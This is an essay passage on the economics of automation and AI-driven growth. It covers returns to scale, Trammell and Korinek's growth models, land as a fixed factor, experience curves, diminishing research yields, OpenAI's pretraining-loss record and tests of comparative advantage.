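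Some firms have increasing returns to scale. McAdam and colleagues found them mostly in manufacturing, transport and information technology. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies*, which covers nearly all incorporated firms in Canada, found a gap of 8 percentage points between high-return and low-return firms within the same industry. *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity* (Kariel and Savagar, 2024) estimates returns in Britain between 1.03 and 1.09, rising since the late 1990s. In the paper's model, this rise alone would have raised British productivity by about 20 percent between 2000 and 2019. Productivity stagnated instead, which the paper attributes largely to higher markups. Firms with more power over prices had less reason to expand, and weak competitors survived.

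AI developers are an extreme case, because training a model is expensive and copying it is cheap. A developer that spends $1 billion on training and $2 an hour on running the model pays an average of $12 an hour if it sells 100 million hours of work, $3 if it sells a billion, and $2.10 if it sells 10 billion. The increasing returns are very large at first but have nearly disappeared by 10 billion hours. Beyond that, more output requires proportionally more chips and power, so it seems reasonable to assume constant returns again.

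All these estimates come from rich market economies since the mid-20th century, and they measure firms that could buy their land and labor from others. Because this record is narrow, the case for assuming constant returns in an automated economy depends more on the replication argument than on the data.

### Growth from accumulation alone

At present, an economy can't keep growing just by building more machines. Suppose a hypothetical economy has 100 workers and no technical progress, and its output is the square root of the product of machines and workers. Each year it saves a fifth of its output to build machines, and 5 percent of its existing machines wear out. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because the same 100 people have to operate them all, but it wears out just as fast. Growth stops at 1,600 machines, when output is 400 and the entire savings of 80 go to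 replacing worn-out machines.

Now suppose that a unit of capital can be either equipment or a machine worker that does one person's job. Let K be all capital of both kinds and L the number of people. Firms then have K + L units to divide between equipment and work, and output is highest when they divide them evenly. (People can't become equipment, so an even split requires K to be at least as large as L.) With (K + L)/2 of each, output is

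Y = √[(K + L)/2 × (K + L)/2] = ½K + ½L

The square root is gone, so capital no longer has diminishing returns. Each additional unit of capital adds half a unit of output, however much capital there already is.

| Years | Output with human workers only | Output with machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 239 | 474 |
| 50 | 314 | 1,777 |
| 100 | 375 | 22,200 |

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write the general form as

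Y = AK + BL

where A is the output of a unit of capital and B the output of a person. Changing the price of a machine worker, or the relative importance of equipment and labor, changes A and B but leaves the equation a straight line. If owners save a share s of output and a share d of capital wears out each year, capital grows by s(AK + BL) − dK. As K becomes large, the human contribution BL becomes negligible and the growth rate settles at

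growth rate = sA − d

In the hypothetical economy, this is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 5 percent a year, without any new inventions. If output consists of machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With an A of 2, the economy would grow by 35 percent a year. Britain currently gets about half a unit of output per unit of capital, by Kariel and Savagar's figures, but people do most of the work there, so this is weak evidence of how much machines could produce alone.

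If technical progress also raises A, the growth rate itself keeps rising. In Trammell and Korinek's example, robots double in number in the first year and triple in the second. They also point out that robots don't have to improve to become worthwhile. As equipment accumulates, wages rise, and once wages are high enough, even an expensive robot is cheaper than a person. This assumes that somebody can build a machine that does all the work at some finite price.

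Machines don't need to do every job for growth to speed up. If they can build more machines without human help, the capital stock can grow very fast while restaurants and hospitals still need people. Trammell and Korinek consider a case where the output of consumer goods depends on capital with an exponent of, for example, one third. If capital then grows by 20 percent a year, consumption grows by almost 7 percent. They put little weight on this case because it requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between capital and labor in making consumer goods. If capital and labor were gross complements there, the shortage of workers would hold consumption back.

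### A fixed factor with a small share of income

Nothing in Y = AK + BL takes up space or uses ore. To add a fixed factor, Trammell and Korinek multiply by land, which here stands for all natural resources. With land earning 5 percent of income,

Y = A × F(K, L)^0.95 × X^0.05

where X is land, A is now the general level of technology, and F combines capital and people with constant returns. In the automated economy F soon consists almost entirely of capital. If owners save a steady share of output, capital eventually grows at the same rate as output, g_Y. Land doesn't grow at all. So, with g_A as the rate of technical progress,

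g_Y = g_A + 0.95 × g_Y

and therefore g_Y = g_A / (1 − 0.95), which is 20 × g_A. Technical progress of 1 percent a year would produce growth of 20 percent a year, and output would double in less than four years.

In today's economy the input that accumulates with output is capital, which earns about a third of income. With a constant population, the same reasoning gives g_Y = g_A / (1 − 0.33), or about one and a half times the rate of technical progress. The same 1 percent produces growth of 1.5 percent, and output takes about 46 years to double. Automation raises growth so much because it moves labor's share of income to an input that can accumulate. (Automated research might raise g_A as well.)

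The result is very sensitive to land's share. With g_A still at 1 percent, a share of 10 percent gives growth of 10 percent a year, and a share of 2 percent gives 50 percent.

It is also a long-run rate, and an economy could take generations to reach it. Suppose machines do nearly all the work, saving and wear are the same as before, and each unit of capital at first yields half a unit of output. Growth then starts at about 6 percent a year and reaches about 9 percent after fifty years and about 13 percent after a hundred. If each unit of capital at first yielded two units of output instead, growth would start at about 34 percent and decline slowly toward 20 percent. So for the first few decades, how fast machines can build machines and what share of output owners reinvest matter more than the factor of twenty.

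Without technical progress, land would eventually stop growth. In the hypothetical economy, this happens only after output has risen about 500,000-fold, compared with fourfold when people do the work. But that calculation holds land's share at 5 percent throughout, which is a strong assumption because the share was measured before any of this growth.

### Complements or substitutes

Land keeps a constant share of income only if the elasticity of substitution between land and all other inputs is one. The next table compares that case with two others. In all three cases, land starts with 5 percent of income, and then every other input grows tenfold or a hundredfold while land stays fixed.

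| Elasticity of substitution | Output when other inputs grow 10 times | Land's share | Output when other inputs grow 100 times | Land's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (gross complements) | 6.9 times | 34% | 17 times | 84% |
| 1 | 8.9 times | 5% | 79 times | 5% |
| 2 (gross substitutes) | 9.3 times | 1.6% | 91 times | 0.5% |

If the elasticity of substitution between land and machines is 0.5, output can never rise more than twentyfold, no matter how many machines there are, and landowners end up with nearly all the income. If it is 2, land hardly matters. Land's low share of income today is compatible with either value, so we can't infer the elasticity from that share alone.

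The trend in the share is more informative. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income and that this share is not appreciably rising. If resources were strong complements, their share should have risen as the rest of the economy grew, unless new technology was raising the productivity of resources at the same pace. Trammell and Korinek also note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. The rare-earth metals in electronics occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so with enough energy people could mine and refine them. The two conclude that a hard resource limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future.

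Growth at the rates these models predict would use up a factor of 5,000 much sooner than growth at today's rates. If energy use grew in step with output, a 5,000-fold increase would take nearly 600 years at 1.5 percent a year, but only 47 years at 20 percent. An economy that doubled every month, close to what Hanson expects of ems, would reach it in about a year. "Foreseeable" therefore covers much less growth than the word suggests, although better efficiency would postpone the limit and energy from outside the Earth might remove it.

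### How Britain came to depend less on land

The Industrial Revolution is the best historical test of whether an economy can substitute away from a fixed factor. Britain's population grew by about 45 percent between 1750 and 1800. Based on the medieval relationship between population and wages, wages should have fallen by a fifth or more, and growing demand for land should have raised rents.

Wages held roughly steady until 1800 and then rose quickly. In the data that Bouscasse and colleagues assembled, land rents stayed nearly flat after 1750 while population and capital both grew fast. They infer that, in addition to ordinary productivity growth, land became less important in production, which means the exponent on land in the Malthusian equation fell.

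The most likely cause is steam power, which let coal replace firewood and draft animals. The timing fits, and Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found that closeness to coalfields explains much of the growth of European cities, but only after 1750. The invention of farming, by contrast, enormously raised output per acre but left people just as dependent on land, and population growth absorbed the gains.

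Britain's substitution of coal for land gives some reason to expect that machine economies could find substitutes for a scarce resource. But Britain also imported cotton, sugar and grain from other people's land, which the world as a whole cannot do, and coal was a large stock of energy already in the ground. For thousands of years before steam, land would have seemed to have no good substitute, and nobody could have estimated from those years how easily coal would replace it. The elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs depends on what people have invented, so it has little autonomy in Haavelmo's sense. Britain's substitution also took several generations, whereas an economy growing at 20 percent a year would need its next substitute within a decade or two.

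### Wright's law

Costs can fall for a reason that is separate from returns to scale. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by the same fraction every time the total number built so far doubled. Similar patterns, known as experience curves or Wright's law, appear in many other industries. The formula is

cost = c × N^(−w)

where N is cumulative output, c is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how fast costs fall. If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20 percent. A robot that costs $100,000 when the industry has built 10,000 of them would cost about $11,000 when it has built 10 million. Returns to scale compare large and small operations at one time. Wright's law depends on everything the industry has ever made, so a small factory can have low costs if it comes late enough.

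In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested how well six formulas forecast costs, using cost and output data for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminum, transistors and memory chips, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each year in each series, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data and forecast the later costs. Wright's law did best, followed closely by a generalized version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of output. A formula based on annual output, which represents economies of scale, did worse at short horizons, so there seems to be some learning beyond the benefits of large factories. A formula that combined Wright's law with Moore's fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

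Wright's law and Moore's law forecast equally well because cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in nearly all the series, an explanation Devendra Sahal had given in 1979. If cumulative output grows by 25 percent a year and cost falls by 10 percent a year, then cost also falls by 28 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, and we can't tell from the data which description is causal.

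The errors also grow quickly with time. Using data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Even so, such extrapolation compares well with the alternatives. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) tested their method on the records of more than 50 technologies. They note that most energy-economy models had overestimated the cost of renewable energy.

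### Cheaper chips and robots

How fast costs would fall with machine labor depends heavily on whether cumulative output or time drives the decline. In the earlier example, a product's cost fell by 10 percent a year while its cumulative output grew by 25 percent a year. If automated factories now doubled cumulative output every year, the cost would keep falling by 10 percent a year if time was the cause, but by 28 percent a year if cumulative output was.

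The ordinary record is little help in choosing between the two laws, because output rarely departs from its trend. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested forecasts for 51 products and again found that the two laws performed about equally well. They also warn that cause and effect may run the other way, since a cheaper product sells more. Their formula for forecast errors implies that forecasts for a production boom are less certain. Part of the error comes from not knowing w exactly, and the variance of that part rises with the square of future output growth. If cumulative output grows five times as fast as it did in the past, that part of the variance is 25 times as large.

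The Second World War provides a better test, because governments ordered weapons for military reasons and not because they had become cheap. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) used a very large wartime dataset and found that growing experience and outside technical progress contributed roughly equally to lower costs. In the example, an equal split would mean that costs fall about 19 percent a year. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki) found that large orders raised productivity in American aircraft production mainly in plants that were already short of capacity. If this is right, the pressure to find better methods mattered as well as the number of airplanes built, and an industry that can add more machine workers might face less of that pressure.

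Wright's law has a reasonable chance of holding in factories run by machines, because one explanation for it requires a complicated task but not a human learner. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives the curve from how often a learner meets different situations. Any learner masters the common ones early and the rare ones late. If there are many kinds of rare situation, improvement follows a power law like Wright's. The same reasoning applies to a language model training on text.

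Production experience would reduce the prices of some products much more than others. Makers of humanoid robots have built few so far, so their cumulative output can double many times in a few years. Chipmakers have already produced vast numbers of transistors, so each further doubling takes much more output, although the industry has kept doubling quickly for decades. The cost of materials may limit how far the prices of both products can fall. Solar power became more expensive for a few years before 2009, partly because its materials did. If machine labor made assembly almost free, ore and energy would account for most of the price of a robot, and more experience in assembling robots would hardly reduce that price.

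## Steady growth and the falling yield of research

The forecast of 20 percent growth in a fully automated economy assumed technical progress of 1 percent a year. How fast technology will improve depends on how much research people and machines do and how much progress each unit of research produces.

The past supports two very different extrapolations. Since the Industrial Revolution, output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year. This steady growth is one of the Kaldor facts, which the economist Nicholas Kaldor described in 1957. In the United States, the long-run rate has stayed close to 2 percent since about 1870, through a depression, two world wars, and the arrival of electricity and computers. If growth continues at this rate for another century, people will be about seven times as rich as they are now.

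Over a longer period, though, growth accelerated, as Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates of English productivity showed. Trammell and Korinek call constant growth "a recent historical anomaly" and see no reason to rule out another acceleration.

### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed a reason for the acceleration. Once somebody has invented a better plow, any number of people can use the idea. So if everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. Kremer combined this with Malthus's argument that better technology turns into more people, which gives

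growth rate of population = k × population

where k is a constant. Under ordinary exponential growth, each doubling takes equally long. Here each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so the population would become infinite within 2,000 years. Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic. No real population can follow the equation forever, but it might hold for a long time before something breaks it.

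The table uses Kremer's population figures, with a more recent one for 2020.

| Period | World population at the start | Growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1500 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 million | 0.59% | 0.7% |
| 1900–1960 | 1.6 billion | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1960–1990 | 3.0 billion | 1.9% | 0.6% |
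| 1990–2020 | 5.3 billion | 1.3% | 0.2% |

The last column barely changes between 1500 and 1990, although the population grew more than twelvefold. Then fertility fell, and new ideas no longer led to more people.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. The regions that started with more people should have invented more. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The few inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out long before. The ranking fits the prediction, but there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

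### Hanson's three eras

Kremer's rule fits poorly before the year 1. If it had held as strongly as it did after 1500, the population would have grown from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to only about 5 million by the year 1, but it actually reached around 170 million. Farming seems to have caused a jump that population size doesn't explain.

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes history as a series of such jumps. In each era, world output grew at a fairly steady rate until a much faster mode of growth replaced it. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Farming sped up growth about 250-fold, and industry about 67-fold. If another jump of similar size follows, output will double every three weeks to three months.

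Both accounts rest on very poor early data. Most population figures before 1500 are educated guesses, and since almost nobody recorded incomes, estimates of early output are mostly those same figures multiplied by a near-subsistence income. Published estimates of world population in the year 1 range from about 170 million to more than 300 million. If it was 300 million, population grew only 0.02 percent a year over the next fifteen centuries, about half its average rate over the previous ten thousand years. In that case, the long acceleration was only two separate speed-ups, one from farming and another after 1500.

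Three eras also contain only two transitions, which are too few to reliably predict the size of another. Hanson chose the eras after seeing the data, and found that a sum of four exponential curves fitted about as well as his three-era version. He called the implication for the future weak. The long record seems to show that the growth rate can change enormously, but not what the next rate will be. Kremer's mechanism is more useful to a forecaster because each half can be checked separately and machine labor might restore the half that no longer holds.

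### Ideas are getting harder to find

If more inventors mean faster progress, modern growth should have accelerated too. The number of researchers has risen many times over in the past century, but technology in the leading economies has improved at a roughly constant rate. In 1995 the American economist Charles Jones offered an explanation, now known as the semi-endogenous growth model:

g_A = c × L^λ / A^β

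Here g_A is the growth rate of technology, A is its level, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. It is usually below one, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β measures how much each advance adds to the difficulty of the next.

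For growth to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must rise at the same rate, so λ × g_L = β × g_A, where g_L is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Therefore

g_A = (λ / β) × g_L

Technology improves steadily only if research effort keeps growing. In the long run, the share of people who do research can't keep rising, so steady growth depends on a growing population.

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how quickly the yield of research has fallen. They divided research spending by the pay of skilled workers to estimate roughly how many researchers it could fund. Keeping up the pace of Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without making growth any faster, and the yield per researcher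 halved about every 13 years. These economy-wide figures include new fields, so the decline can't be explained by good ideas moving elsewhere as older fields such as chips mature.

From these results, Trammell and Korinek take a value of about 1/3 for λ/β, the ratio of returns to difficulty. At that ratio, each time technology doubles, eight times as many researchers are needed to keep improving it at the same percentage rate.

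So steady growth looks like a confluent relation in Haavelmo's sense. The yield of research fell while research effort grew by about 4 percent a year, and the two together produced technological progress of around 1.4 percent a year. Other things, such as longer schooling, accounted for the rest of the 2 percent growth. If the share of people in research stops rising and population grows by 1 percent a year, technology will improve by only 0.33 percent a year and take about 200 years to double. If the population also stops growing, long-run growth will stop too. Extrapolating the 2 percent therefore looks doubtful even without machine labor.

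### Automating research but not production

Now suppose that machines can do research, while producing goods still takes people. The stock of machines grows along with output, and output grows with both technology and the number of people. Research effort is then proportional to A × L instead of L, so

g_A = c × (A × L)^λ / A^β = c × L^λ / A^(β−λ)

and the steady growth rate becomes

g_A = λ / (β − λ) × g_L

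With λ/β at 1/3, the new fraction is 1/2. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, automating research raises long-run growth from 0.33 to 0.5 percent. The gain is small because doubling technology only doubles the number of research machines but makes research eight times as demanding, so more people are still needed to make up the difference.

That result describes the very long run, and the first few decades could be quite different. In an invented example, λ is 0.5, β is 1.5, and technology is improving by 2 percent a year when machines suddenly raise research effort tenfold and hold it there. Progress jumps to 6.3 percent a year, falls to 3.2 percent after ten years, and returns to 2 percent after 23 years. By then technology is 2.15 times as advanced as at the start, a level it would have taken 38 years to reach at a constant 2 percent.

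A tenfold increase may be modest. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months for six years. The shortage of people to build chips would eventually slow the expansion, but information-processing equipment is less than 2 percent of American GDP, so spending on it could rise greatly first. The burst might also last long enough for the AI researchers to find ways to automate production, and then growth would never settle at 0.5 percent.

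### Higher ratios for chips and software

The ratio of 1/3 is an average over very different kinds of research, all done by humans. Trammell and Korinek discuss several higher estimates. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that as research expanded it drew in less able people, which made ideas look harder to find than they are. Correcting for this gives a ratio of about 3/5, which may suit machines better, since their owners can copy the best one. For chips, the ratio is about 5, because efficiency has grown about five times as fast as research effort. For AI software, the ratio is above 1, because efficiency, measured by the computing power needed for a given capability, has roughly doubled each year, while the number of researchers has grown a little more slowly.

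The next table assumes that the number of people, including human researchers, grows by 1 percent a year. With automated research, each doubling of the technology also doubles the number of machine researchers.

| Technology | Ratio of returns to difficulty | Research needed to keep up the pace after technology doubles | Long-run growth, human research | Long-run growth, automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
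| Whole economy | 1/3 | 8 times | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| Whole economy, equally able researchers | 3/5 | 3.2 times | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| AI software | just over 1 | just under 2 times | just over 1% | keeps accelerating |
| Chips | 5 | 1.15 times | 5% | keeps accelerating |

Technological progress accelerates only if the ratio is above one. Each doubling of technology then supplies twice the researchers but requires less than twice the research, so the next doubling comes sooner.

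The figure for chips assumes that chipmakers learned nothing useful from other industries, and automated research would need more than chips. The figure for software is so close to one that the choice of data can put it on either side. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It also cites growth in AI-lab staff of roughly 140 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. As continuous annual rates, efficiency grew by 99 percent and staff by 88 percent, a ratio of about 1.1. But the confidence interval for efficiency alone allows ratios from about 0.7 to 2.1, and the two periods barely overlap.

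Counting computing power as part of research effort could also change the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold each year. If labs' experiments have grown at the same pace, and computing power is the input that matters, the ratio drops to about 0.6. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes more generally that the apparent pace of progress depends on whether one counts human effort or machine computation. Machine computation seems more relevant for a forecast of automated research, because the automated researchers would run on it.

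Some of the progress may have come from better data rather than clever research. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were tiny by current standards and the tests were fairly easy, so the split might differ at the frontier. If it holds there, extra machine researchers may run short of data to learn from. Trammell and Korinek likewise worry that further advances may need records of what people learn at work, and that such records grow with the economy rather than with the number of chips.

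A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible gives a more direct measure of how much work an improvement takes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each 1 percent gain took people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold gain took a little under three years of full-time work for one person. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and an average can't show whether later gains were harder to find than early ones.

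### Automating production as well

When machines also do the production, a much lower ratio is enough for explosive growth. Suppose that inputs which can accumulate earn a share α of income. A 1 percent improvement in technology then eventually raises output, and with it the stock of machines, by 1/(1 − α) percent. To maintain the pace of progress after that improvement, research effort has to rise by β/λ percent. If machines do the research, growth keeps accelerating whenever the supply exceeds the requirement:

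1 / (1 − α) > β / λ, or equivalently λ / β > 1 − α

If natural resources earn 5 percent of income, as before, α is 0.95 and each 1 percent improvement brings 20 percent more machines. Research needs only 3 percent more effort if the ratio is 1/3. Any ratio above 1/20 would be enough for explosive growth, so even a much more pessimistic estimate than that of Bloom and colleagues would permit it.

Trammell and Korinek point out that this is Kremer's model with machines in place of people. In his model, more people produced more ideas, which in turn supported more people. That loop broke when rising incomes no longer led people to have more children, but owners of profitable machines would presumably keep building them. This is the best argument for taking the long acceleration seriously, and it doesn't depend on estimates of the population in the year 1.

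As with Kremer's population, output can't become infinite. If natural resources are gross complements to machines, their share of income rises, and with a ratio of 1/3 the acceleration ends once that share passes about a third.

### Research that won't run in parallel

Constant growth alongside a rising number of researchers has another possible explanation. Perhaps ideas are no harder to find than before, but extra researchers hardly help because each experiment has to wait for the results of the last one. In that case

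g_A = f(L)

where f rises with the number of researchers but never exceeds some maximum. If the maximum is 3 percent a year, ten billion machine researchers will not deliver 4 percent. Automating research would push growth toward the ceiling and no further.

The data that Bloom and colleagues used can't rule out the ceiling model. They identify only the ratio λ/β, which can be the same whether both exponents are large or tiny, and the ceiling model resembles a world where both are close to zero. The two explanations give similar forecasts for human researchers but vastly different ones for machines.

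Machines may face a higher ceiling than people do. People exchange ideas slowly, by talking and writing, whereas one large AI system can use many chips at once and pass information between them quickly. It might also consider combinations of ideas too large for a human mind to hold. Faster machines would shorten the thinking and programming steps, but not steps such as waiting for a crop to grow. Trammell and Korinek allow for a ceiling that rises with technology, but say that the speed of that rise is still a matter of speculation.

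In other models, incentives limit growth. A firm invests in research because a better product earns extra profit until a rival improves on it. If improvements arrived every week, that profit would last only a week and might not cover the cost of the research. Many models of this type already treat capital as the only input to research, yet they don't predict an explosion. Trammell and Korinek describe one by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which automating part of research reduces growth, because new products become obsolete sooner and firms have less reason to develop them.

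The incentive argument depends on who pays for the research. Governments fund research without expecting a monopoly, and a company that uses its own improvements to build its next machine gets some benefit even if competitors soon catch up. Cheap machine researchers would also lower the costs a company has to recover before that happens. The limit on parallel work is more worrying than the incentive problem, because neither changing the funding nor copying more researchers would remove it.

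### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

AI research is the one field where machines already do a substantial part of the work, so its recent record might help in choosing between these models. Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure of success, called loss or log-perplexity. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a better model would score lower.

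*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of this number for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. At METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) worked with Tom Cunningham to fit two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year before February 2026 and by about 17 percent a year afterward.

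But loss measures only results, and the yield of research is results divided by effort. OpenAI's chart doesn't show how many people worked on each model or how much computing power it took, though Raschka regrets only the second omission. If effort had also increased sevenfold, the yield would be unchanged. Staff numbers growing at 140 percent a year increase sevenfold in a little over two years. *From Grind to Grasp* notes that progress can also speed up in calendar time while each comparable improvement takes more total work. The semi-endogenous model predicts this when research effort grows fast enough.

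In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) argues that ordinary causes may explain the whole break. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, its new models benefited all at once from two years of accumulated human research and from computing power that the company had not been able to use well before. The commenter doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation. That seems right, since it requires no change in how productive research is.

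Loss is also an incomplete measure of what models can do. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), pretraining strength differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. METR researchers noted on December 5 that two broad indices of capability show no break matching the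 one in OpenAI's loss.

The measurement could also be misleading. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this, although that would distort the early part of the record more than the 2026 break. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artifact. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki himself lists as a difficulty that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Without knowing that, it is hard to say whether a fall of 0.1 now represents more or less progress than the same fall did in 2023.

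The record is some evidence against a hard ceiling on parallel research, at least in pretraining. If the field had been near its maximum speed, progress could not have become seven times as fast. But if the commenter is right about the backlog, some of that speedup came from earlier work arriving late, which weakens this evidence.

It shows much less about research in the rest of the economy. An AI lab can test many ideas in a day, while a drug trial may take years. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarizes work by economist Ben Jones, who argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt new products would limit innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. These limits could keep the economy-wide ratio near 1/3 even if the ratio for AI software were well above one. Trammell and Korinek found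 no sign of accelerating economic growth in data up to 2025. They add that theories of runaway AI research predict little warning in economic statistics, so its absence is not strong evidence either way.

Outsiders would need figures for staff and experimental computing power, as well as the loss curve, to estimate λ/β for AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to one lab. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

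## Specialization, comparative advantage and trade

The growth models so far mostly treat people and machine workers as interchangeable, so only their total number matters. Real economies rely on workers who do different jobs and trade what they produce. Some economists expect this specialization and trade to keep people employed even if machines become better at every task, because a less productive partner can still gain from trade.

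Three claims about specialization and trade are easy to confuse. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that workers specialize more narrowly as markets grow. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that two parties gain from trade when each makes the goods it can produce by giving up less of other goods than the other party would, even if one of them is better at making everything. The gravity equation describes a statistical pattern in which places trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart.

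### What limits the division of labor

In Adam Smith's example, ten workers in a pin factory each did one or two steps and together made about 48,000 pins a day. Working alone and untrained, each might not have made twenty. Smith thought that repeating one step made workers quicker, saved the time they would lose by switching, and led some to invent better tools. But specialists need enough customers, so a farmer in the remote Scottish Highlands had to be his own butcher, baker and brewer.

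Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that coordination costs, rather than the number of customers, usually limit specialization. Dividing a job further adds handoffs, misunderstandings and chances to shirk, and firms stop when these costs outweigh the gain. A large city, for example, has many pediatricians who do much the same work. If only a shortage of patients stopped them from specializing further, each would have narrowed their practice until nobody else in the city offered the same service.

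### Testing comparative advantage

*Old Idea, New Insights* (Costinot and Donaldson, 2017) restates Ricardo's example, in which Portugal makes both wine and cloth more efficiently than England, but its lead is smaller in cloth. England therefore has a comparative advantage in cloth and exports it. The logic is sound but hard to test, because it depends on what each good would cost in a country that didn't trade, and almost all market economies trade.

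Japan is a rare exception. Its rulers cut off nearly all foreign trade in the 1630s, and by the 1850s it had 30 million people and busy domestic markets whose prices merchants had recorded. Western powers then forced it to open to trade from July 1859, with tariffs capped at 5 percent. Technology changed little over the next two decades, so the prices from before 1859 show what Japan could make cheaply on its own.

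If Ricardo was right, Japan should have exported goods that had been relatively cheap during its isolation and imported goods that had been relatively expensive. Bernhofen and Brown (2004), in *A Direct Test of the Theory of Comparative Advantage*, found this pattern in every year from 1868 to 1875, on average across all goods. According to their later summary in Microeconomic Insights, by 1869 the real price of silk products, the main export, had doubled, while many imported goods had become 30 to 75 percent cheaper.

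The old prices also put an upper limit on the gains. Suppose Japan exports silk worth 100 coins at the old prices in exchange for cloth that would once have cost 180 coins at home. The country then gains at most 80 coins. The true gain is smaller because, as farmers switch to silk, each extra bale costs more to produce than the old price. Using this method, Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, put the gain at no more than 8 to 9 percent of GDP. An earlier historian had suggested as much as 65 percent, based mainly on the large changes in prices. But those changes applied to few goods, since imports were still only about 4 percent of GDP in the mid-1870s.

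Arnaud Costinot and Dave Donaldson ran a different test in 2012, using farmland. Agronomists can predict from soil and climate how well a field would grow crops that nobody has planted there, so economists can estimate how much of one crop a country gives up by growing another. Across 17 crops and 55 countries, a country that the theory predicted would grow 1 percent more of a crop actually grew about 0.2 percent more. The direction matches the theory, but a complete theory would have given 1 percent.

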